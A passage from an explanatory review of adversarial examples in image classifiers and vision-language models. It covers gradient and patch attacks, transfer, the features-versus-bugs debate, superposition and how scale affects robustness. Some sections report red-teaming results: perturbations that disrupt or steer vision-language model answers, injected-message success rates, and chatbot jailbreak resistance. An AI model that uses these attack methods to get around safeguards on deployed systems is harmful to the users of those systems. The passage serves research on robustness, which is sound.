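| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 99.2% | One-step sign method | 0.3 | 6.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 59.8% | Auto-PGD, two losses | 1/255 | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 76.4% | Auto-PGD, two losses | 2/255 | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 77.2% | Auto-PGD, two losses | 2/255 | 0.0% |
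| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 77.8% | Auto-PGD, two losses | 2/255 | 0.0% |

A budget of 1/255, a single step on the screen's scale, was enough to defeat CLIP ViT-B/32 on essentially every ImageNet picture. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that the same budget reduced this model's average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 64.0% to 0.0%. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) gives CLIP's accuracy as 0.0% on each of eight datasets after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

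Ordinary ImageNet classifiers do no better. Inception v3, the network used with the random-resizing defence, has a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% on unaltered pictures. When attacked with pixel changes limited to 0.031, its accuracy was 0.0% even with the defence in place, and it would be easier to attack without the defence.

DINOv2 is an encoder that learns from images without labels. Khodabandeh and colleagues report DINOv2 results for versions with extra training against perturbations. One small version, trained with changes of up to 4/255, scored 69.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 30.7% with perturbations of up to 4/255 and 2.9% with perturbations of up to 8/255. DINOv2 without this training would very probably score lower at both perturbation sizes. Encoders like this also supply features for other tasks, and *Dithering Defense* (2026) extends robustness tests of DINOv2 to outlining objects,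 estimating depth and retrieving similar images.

A robust accuracy of zero requires only one harmful change per picture, so it does not mean that most small changes cause errors. The zeros also hide any differences between the models, since a larger CLIP might withstand slightly larger changes than a smaller one and still score 0.0% at 2/255. By contrast, Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy on the selected photographs of ImageNet-A for a CLIP of the same size as the ViT-L/14 in the table.

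### Printed objects and patches

Changing each pixel by a few steps can still cause errors after the image is printed and photographed, even though the camera blurs fine detail and changes the colours. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and others printed perturbed pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. The same year, Mahmood Sharif and others used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition systems.

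Averaging the gradient over random transformations, the method that defeated the resizing defence, came from work on physical objects. If *t* is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big]$$

and estimates the right-hand side from a sample of simulated views. The resulting pattern has to work across the whole range of views, so it is less likely to depend on exact pixel values. In 2017 Anish Athalye and others used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

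An adversarial patch does not need to be hard to see. The attacker can change the pixels in one small area by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone. In 2017, Tom Brown and others printed a sticker that, when placed beside a banana, caused a classifier to label the banana "toaster". These demonstrations show that computed changes can still cause errors when photographed, but most used larger, more visible changes than a budget of 8/255 allows.

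### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Visible patches exceed the usual budgets for pixel changes, and other attackers may have no reason to stay within them either. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter needs people to understand the picture, but doesn't need to keep every pixel within 8 steps of an original. They could crop it, draw on it or take a different photograph. The spammers of 2004 had the same freedom, since their messages only had to remain readable. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and others argued that much of the research gave no realistic situation in which an attacker would be limited to such small changes.

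The attacks in the table also assume access to the model's weights. That is realistic for CLIP, which anyone can download, but less so for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the network's design and training method and let them submit images to it. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust.

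Mądry and colleagues defend a limit on the largest change to any pixel as a natural starting point, but say that better measures of visual similarity are needed. The limit is practical because it keeps the correct answer the same, so a researcher can test thousands of altered pictures without asking people to relabel them. Relabeling would be necessary if the attacker could redraw the scene.

The criticism affects low and high scores differently. A model that scores 0.0% at 1/255 will also fail under any looser rules that give the attacker the same access, because the attacker can still use the tiny changes. A high score at 8/255 carries over to other rules much less well. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against perturbations limited by the largest change to any pixel gives limited protection when the attacker's budget is measured differently, and a patch or an unusual camera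 angle falls outside the budget altogether.

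## Why the same images defeat different models

An image that defeats one model often defeats another, an effect called transfer. Selected photographs transfer in large part because networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts and so make many of the same errors. Transfer is harder to explain for computed perturbations, because an attacker fits them to the weights of one network, and a separately trained network has different weights.

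### How far each kind of image carries over

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the ImageNet-A photographs defeated every architecture they first tested, including vision transformers. They contrasted this with a 2018 study by Su and others of 18 ImageNet models, in which most perturbations computed against one model worked only on other models of the same family.

The photographs no longer defeat every kind of model, since CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies most of ImageNet-A correctly. How much has changed for perturbations is less clear. They transfer better when an attacker computes them against several networks at once. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten networks and a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the common 8/255. Their attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two other networks. Flipping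 the perturbations upside down before adding them changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels, so the exact pattern mattered. All twelve networks were Inception or ResNet models, so the experiment shows strong transfer to unseen networks but doesn't test transfer to other families.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that perturbations transfer because they alter patterns that really predict the label. Training makes a network use any such pattern, whether or not people can see it.

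They define a feature as any number computed from a picture, written *f*(*x*). With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

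A non-robust feature can pass the first test and fail the second. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case, with classes that follow bell curves, in which the best classifier relies on such features. Suppose that each picture consists of two independent numbers. In cats they average +5 and +0.1, and in dogs −5 and −0.1. The first number varies a lot (a standard deviation of 5) and the second very little (0.05). The first number alone would identify 84% of the animals and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier multiplies each number by its average for cats divided by its variance:

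$$\text{score}=\frac{5}{25}\,x_1+\frac{0.1}{0.0025}\,x_2=0.2\,x_1+40\,x_2$$

An average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5, and any positive score means "cat". Lowering the second input number by 0.2 changes its contribution from 4 to −4, so the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3, which means "dog". Lowering the first input number by 0.2 reduces the score by only 0.04. Another classifier trained on different cats and dogs from the same source would have nearly the same weights, so the same small change would defeat it too.

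### Training on the wrong labels

Real photographs have no such tidy pair of numbers, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
3. They computed a small perturbation that made the network give the picture its target class. The budget was equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 2 steps out of 255.
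4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class. A person would still see a cat, now labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

The experiment was repeated on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images.

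| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned from the visible animals would call ordinary cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer.

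Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the robust features. They took a network already trained to resist perturbations and altered random pictures until the network's internal representation of each one matched that of a training picture. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the training pictures affect vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

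To connect this to transfer, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often defeated the architectures that had learned most from these pictures, as expected if transfer depends on two networks using the same features.

Selected photographs have been harder to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, with the correct labels, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% was still below 2%. The training set had only about 30 pictures per class, but the result suggests that the photographs share no simple cue that a network can pick up quickly.

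### Replies to the experiment

One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. A perturbation towards "deer" could make a cat very slightly more deer-like in ways a person would recognise if they were stronger. With random labels, the original animal is unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace would help to predict it.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on just ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so visible features could account for at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. After training on the fixed-rule set, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% score from the fixed-rule set, though lower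 than 63.3%, is therefore better evidence for features that people cannot see.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such features. Nakkiran computed perturbations that defeated one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right label. Nakkiran then tested them on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the wrong-label experiment, moving every label to the next class on the list. These are the results for a budget of 8/255:

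| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After wrong-label training: correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After wrong-label training: next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to recognize the visible objects but gave them the wrong names. Even when the pictures were made with standard PGD, the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. When the attack had a limit on the total squared change, the network gave the correct label more often (33.2%, versus 27.3% for the shifted label), so the balance between visible and invisible features depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

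Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features: telling nearly black squares from nearly white ones. A tenth of the training labels were wrong. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised 99.9% of the labels changed its answer for almost every test square after a shift of 0.01 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Memorising bad labels can therefore create vulnerability even when a perfectly robust solution exists.

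In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that overfitting and high dimensionality can also cause adversarial examples. They argue that fixing these faults would not be enough, because networks would still use predictive features that an attacker can reverse. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports their explanation of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two causes and calls perturbations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights "adversarial bugs".

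Researchers still disagree about what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which a few pixel changes could imitate. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that fine detail can be informative by training networks to classify pictures from their finest detail alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

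### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer and colleagues' experiments on spheres showed that in many dimensions, a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input. This explains why attackers find errors so easily, but not why two networks make the same ones. Each network could have errors close to every image but in different directions. A perturbation would then defeat only the network it was made for, as Nakkiran's perturbations do.

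A geometric account of transfer also has to explain why the directions are similar across models. In the example of the two numbers, they are similar because both classifiers learn from the same data. According to a newer account, the similarity comes from how networks store what they have learned.

### Features that share neurons

In its last layer, ResNet-18 represents a picture as 512 numbers, from which it computes scores for 1,000 classes. Each class corresponds to a direction in this 512-dimensional space, where at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Some of the 1,000 class directions must therefore overlap, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. Researchers call this packing of directions superposition, and it can occur with any features a network represents.

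If *a* is the strength of a feature and **v** its direction (with a length of 1), the network's reading for feature *j* is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The sum is the interference from other features, and it is usually small because few features are active in an ordinary picture. But suppose 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", without making the picture look any more like a cat. Many small effects add up, much as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

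In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in tiny networks with 100 input features and 20 neurons. Packing in more features generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them against perturbations made them pack in fewer.

The evidence from a full ResNet-18 is indirect, because packing could not be controlled there. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the packed features, worked better on versions of ResNet-18 trained to resist perturbations, which suggests that those versions packed less. In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary pictures activated an average of 126 separated features, and pictures altered with PGD activated 351. Pictures altered with the one-step attack activated only 128, so the extra activity does not accompany every attack.

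In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether attacks transfer between networks. They trained small networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the input features tended to occur together. When the features were independent, the networks arranged them in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when the correlations were strong enough to make every network arrange the features in nearly the same way. In a network with enough room to keep the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

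The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. When that layer had only two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The narrowest network was also only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the widest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that packing is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

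The packing explanation is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since under either one, networks trained on similar data would have similar weaknesses. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing how much a full-size network packs while keeping its training data the same, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to do that.

### From image encoders to vision-language models

Developers of vision-language models often use image encoders that anyone can download. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured how often perturbations computed only against the encoder affected the whole model's description of a picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four open models. Another language model judged whether the new description still matched the original picture's description (disruption) and whether it matched a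 different picture chosen in advance (control). These are the results at their smallest budget, about 13/255:

| Model | Disruption | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Disruption is easier than control because almost any wrong description counts, while control requires a particular one. Larger perturbation budgets, up to 51/255, never raised the control rate above 47.1% for any model, and the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at 1.6%.

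Each perturbation was made using the tested model's own encoder, so the rates show that encoder errors carry through to the written answer, but not that a perturbation made for one encoder would defeat another. Separate products built on the same encoder could fail on the same images.

Attackers succeed even less often when they want the model to produce particular words. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the 60% to 80% success rates reported in earlier papers on these models count disrupted answers together with controlled ones. They asked four open models the same harmless questions about ordinary images and about versions with perturbations of up to 16/255, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. An automatic comparison found different wording in 66.4% of the pairs, and a language model judged the change substantial in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to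 the attacker's chosen message, and two (0.030%) contained the message itself. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model would be copying out text anyway.

The 66.4% figure is also an average across models that responded very differently to these perturbations. BLIP-2 produced a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed, even when it was one of the models used to compute the perturbations. The other three models changed their wording in more than 99% of cases. Liu and Lao suggest several possible reasons, including BLIP-2's lower image resolution, but have not tested them.

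### Do people share the weakness?

If perturbations alter features that predict what a picture shows, people might respond to them too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 people each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then asking them to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The ten networks used to compute the perturbations each had an extra layer that imitated the blurring at the edges of human vision. The control was again the same perturbations turned upside down.

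People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and probably the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the control (95% confidence interval), a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.66).

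In another part of the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, people had to choose between two wrong labels for a picture, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to see. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

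With no time limit, the perturbations generally did not change what people said a picture showed. But perturbations of 32/255 are visible. In an untimed cat-and-dog test by Veerabadran and colleagues, the error rate was 13.5% with these perturbations and 8.9% with the control, so part of the original effect could come from covering up important parts of the animal.

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and about 390 people in each. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, for example, the researchers perturbed one version towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock", and asked which looked more like an elephant. On average, participants chose the networks' answer more often than the 50% expected by chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5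 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals). This bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about how well people and networks agree on adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate a machine's label for many kinds of these images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and fell almost to chance in more carefully controlled experiments. It attributes much of the earlier agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Such guesses are less likely to explain the later results of Veerabadran and colleagues, because their participants compared two almost identical versions of the same picture.

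The results are evidence against the idea that model vision is completely unlike human vision, since people lean slightly toward the same answers as the networks. But a bias of 3 to 7 points on a question with no right answer is far smaller than the 57% to 89% success rate Elsayed and colleagues had against networks they had not used to make the images. However, the people in these experiments saw only perturbations computed against networks. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people are more robust or would also be vulnerable to perturbations made for them.

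## What greater capability has fixed and what it has not

The first networks tested on ImageNet-A recognised about 2% of its photographs, and in April 2025 a model from Meta recognised 92.6%. Models have not improved in this way against computed perturbations, but ordinary models, including a CLIP model that does well on ImageNet-A, still misclassify almost every picture under a gradient attack. Greater capability may have brought robustness to one kind of adversarial example and not the other, or models may simply have become good enough to pass a test whose pictures never change. Knowing what raised the ImageNet-A scores would help to tell which.

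### Attempts up to 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues first compared different ways of training ResNet-50 without changing its design. Most were forms of data augmentation, which alters the training pictures to give the network more variety.

| Training | What it does | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on perturbed pictures | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Repaints pictures with textures from art | 2.30% |
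| AugMix | Blends several altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Covers a random region | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps statistics of internal features between pictures | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Averages two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one picture onto another | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21K | Trains first on about 14 million labelled photographs | 11.41% |

Style transfer teaches a network to use shape instead of texture, and it greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures. It added only 0.13 points to accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a preference for texture is unlikely to be the main reason ResNet-50 fails there. Training on ten times as much labelled data helped more than any augmentation, but the network still got almost nine pictures in ten wrong. Even training on most of ImageNet-A did not help ResNet-50 classify the rest.

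New architectures made a bigger difference. Res2Net, a variant of ResNet that processes features at several scales within each block, reached 14.59% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152. The three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, scored 7.25%, 19.1% and 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a more promising way to improve robustness than augmentation or more labelled data.

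The new designs looked better than they were, partly because the filtering favours networks whose errors differ from ResNet-50's. DeiT was also trained with Mixup, which had added about 4 points to ResNet-50's score.

### From 28% to 92.6%

CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 71.3% on ImageNet-A in tests by Taesiri and colleagues. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is 76.4%, about the same as ResNet-50's, so ordinary accuracy cannot explain why it does better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

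Later models with the same basic approach improved further. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's family of such models and compared them with the strongest competing models. All scores below are zero-shot.

| Model | Parameters in image network (billions) | Image width (pixels) | Training images (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 | 224 | 10 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
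| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 | 224 | 10 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 | 224 | 5.4 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP-L | 0.3 | 384 | 10 | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.3 | 384 | 10 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 | 336 | 5.4 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 | 224 | 2 | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| EVA 18B+ | 17.5 | 336 | 2 | 83.9% | 88.9% |
| LiT-22B | 21.7 | 224 | 15 | 85.9% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 1.1 | 384 | 10 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
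| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 | 448 | 5.4 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The top scores are slightly inflated because Bolya and colleagues tried two ways of making each picture square, cropping the centre and squashing the whole picture, and reported whichever gave the higher accuracy on each test set. ImageNet-A scores are unusually sensitive to this choice.

Even so, the set leaves little room to measure further improvement. Perception Encoder G gets about 555 of the 7,500 pictures wrong, and Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 have a wrong label, so bad labels could account for more than three-quarters of its errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, as Guo's annotator found, the model's answers must match some of the wrong labels.

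Most published models score far below this. When Peychev and colleagues ran 962 models on ImageNet-A, 801 got less than 30% right. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary images scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, but scores climbed quickly as ordinary accuracy rose above 80%. The researchers thought the number of parameters was the main cause, but larger models also tend to have more training data and larger input images.

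### Data, size, resolution and training

SigLIP2-L and SigLIP2-g-opt have the same amount of training data and the same image width, but SigLIP2-g-opt has more than three times as many parameters and scores 6.2 points higher on ImageNet-A. The three Perception Encoders are a less clean test of size because the larger ones also take larger images, and the two smaller ones had extra training to imitate the largest. That training raised the L model's score from 85.6% to 88.9%.

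SigLIP-L and SigLIP2-L match in size, image width and amount of data, and differ mainly in how Google trained them. SigLIP2-L, the newer model, scores 1 point higher on ImageNet and 7.8 points higher on ImageNet-A.

Bolya and colleagues examined the effect of training in more detail. They started with a CLIP-style network of the same design as ViT-L/14 and kept both the 2.3 billion captioned pictures and the total computation roughly fixed. They then added changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

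| Change added | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.9% | 73.7% | 68.3% |
| Small images early in training, larger ones later | 78.9% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Larger batches, and twice as many pictures processed | 79.5% | 74.1% | 71.8% |
| Different optimiser and faster learning | 79.9% | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| Final image width of 336 pixels instead of 224 | 80.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
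| Extra information about relative position | 80.7% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| A new way of combining features from different regions | 81.0% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Random crops, flips and colour changes | 81.1% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| Practice with parts of the picture hidden | 81.3% | 80.9% | 82.8% |

These changes added 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, 7.2 on ObjectNet and only 2.4 on ImageNet, with no new pictures and almost no increase in the network's size.

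The largest single gain on ImageNet-A, 5.7 points, came with larger images. The same change added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on ObjectNet. This fits the earlier finding that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, since a larger image shows them in more detail. Part of the progress on ImageNet-A therefore comes from better recognition of small objects, which is useful but different from ignoring a misleading background.

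Large images are not essential, however. LiT-22B passed 90% at a width of 224 pixels, and EVA gained only 1.6 points from the same increase in width. Both networks are more than 50 times the size of the L models, so very large networks don't seem to need much of the extra detail.

The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Moving from ImageNet to web pictures clearly helped, since CLIP far outscored ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images. Simply adding more web pictures appears to help little. The starting model in the table was trained on nearly six times as many pictures as the original CLIP ViT-L/14 but scored slightly lower on ImageNet-A, at 68.3% against 71.3%. Different groups tested the two models, so the 3-point gap may mean nothing, but there is no sign of a large benefit from the extra pictures.

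### Could the models have seen the answers?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a training set of billions of web images could easily contain some of them, along with text that gives the correct label. It could also contain close matches, such as another photograph of the same animal on the same rock.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied both possibilities with LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. They found that it contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. Leakage does happen, but copies at this rate could add at most about 3 points to a score, which is not enough to raise a model from 2% to 71%.

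Close matches are more common than copies and could matter more. The researchers measured closeness as the cosine similarity between the vectors a CLIP model produces for two pictures. A CLIP model trained on LAION got 35% of the drawings right when the closest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. That gap does not prove that the matches help, because drawings that resemble many web pictures may also be clearer.

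The researchers therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. If *s* is the similarity between two pictures, they deleted a LAION picture *x* whenever, for some test picture *t*,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet training set}} s(t,z)$$

For each test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training picture. This left CLIP with no closer matches to train on than an ImageNet network would have had. CLIP's accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so they conclude that close matches cannot be the main reason for its performance.

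The experiment used a small CLIP model and about 200 million images. Perception Encoder's training set is 27 times as large and may contain more of the test images, so leakage could still affect small differences near the top of the table, such as the 2.1 points between SigLIP2-g-opt and Perception Encoder G.

ObjectNet provides another check because its photographs were not on the web before the test and were not chosen for fooling a model. Each one also has a red border so that developers can find and remove copies. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, Perception Encoder G scores 88.2%, compared with 29% for ResNet-152. The two models were tested in somewhat different ways, but the differences are too small to explain a gain of 59 points, so the improvement on difficult photographs extends beyond those that ResNet-50 got wrong.

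### Two correlations

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), co-written by two of ImageNet-A's creators, Basart and Hendrycks, tested how closely safety scores follow capability. The paper argues that if a safety test mostly tracks capability, developers can present an ordinary improvement, such as a larger model, as progress on safety. For vision models, it measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and compared this with two kinds of robustness. The correlation was 97.9% for accuracy on ImageNet-A and −41.8% for robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

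The ImageNet-A and PGD figures come from different groups of models, which weakens the apparent pattern that greater capability fixes failures on selected photographs and worsens those on perturbations. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues used 63 standard models, from ResNet-18 to CLIP and DINOv2. For PGD, they used networks nearly all trained against perturbations. Of the 64 entries in their PGD list, 52 are versions of four ResNet designs, trained with perturbation budgets that range from almost nothing to very large.

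Training against perturbations usually costs some ordinary accuracy, and larger training budgets cost more. That alone can make the correlation negative, even if more capable designs are also more robust. Here are six imaginary networks:

| Design | Training against perturbations | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak | 70% | 1% |
| Small | Medium | 64% | 8% |
| Small | Strong | 54% | 25% |
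| Large | Weak | 76% | 2% |
| Large | Medium | 71% | 12% |
| Large | Strong | 62% | 32% |

The large design does better on both measures at every strength of training. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If *dᵢ* is the difference between a network's two ranks and *n* is the number of networks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 58}{6\times 35}\approx -0.66$$

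The result is −66%, because differences in training swamp the difference between the designs.

Scores near zero probably add to the effect in the real data. Changing every value of a picture by 8/255 produces a total change of about 12, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many of the networks on the list had trained with budgets of 0.01 to 0.5 on that scale. They would have kept nearly all their ordinary accuracy but had little protection against so large an attack, which puts them near the top of the ranking for ordinary accuracy and near the bottom of the ranking for accuracy under attack.

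The −41.8% is therefore mainly evidence that robustness training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It shows that a high ImageNet score does not indicate high robust accuracy in a mixed group of such networks, but it is weak evidence on whether an ordinary model becomes more robust as it becomes more capable. Using the 63 standard models for both tests would not have settled this, because most of them would probably have scored so close to zero at 8/255 that their ranking would have been noise.

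Ren and colleagues suggest that performance on fixed tests may be more closely tied to capability than performance against attacks that adapt to the model. Their results for language models, from a single group of 26 chatbots, only partly support this. Capability correlated 81.5% with accuracy on the filtered questions of ANLI, but between −28.4% and −42.8% with resistance to three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. The jailbreaks were also a fixed test, since they had been prepared against other models and were the same for every chatbot, yet the more capable chatbots did not resist them better. This may be because resistance to jailbreaks depends on what developers train a chatbot to refuse as well as on its general ability.

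More accurate vision models also do not reliably have better-calibrated confidence. Across standard models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 15.2% between ImageNet accuracy and calibration, measured by calibration error. With the Brier score, the correlation was 98.5%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

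### Scale without robustness training

A fairer test of capability would compare ordinary models of different sizes on altered pictures. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The alterations, made without using any model's gradient, included semi-transparent geometric patterns, random changes, added objects, noise and blur, and artistic versions of the same classes. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's correctly classified pictures that it got wrong after the change.

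Averaged over the six types of change, the success rate fell slowly with the number of training images *N*:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, so 18,000 times as much data prevents roughly a third of the failures. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger drop, of 13.4 points. The two effects overlap because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59).

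The best model was DINOv2-G, with a success rate of 10.3%. The SigLIP models came close, but had about 155 times as much training data. Zimmerli and colleagues credit DINOv2's result to the careful selection of its training pictures. Most of the CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would predict. On pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest geometric pattern tested, while several models often lost much of their accuracy under the lightest.

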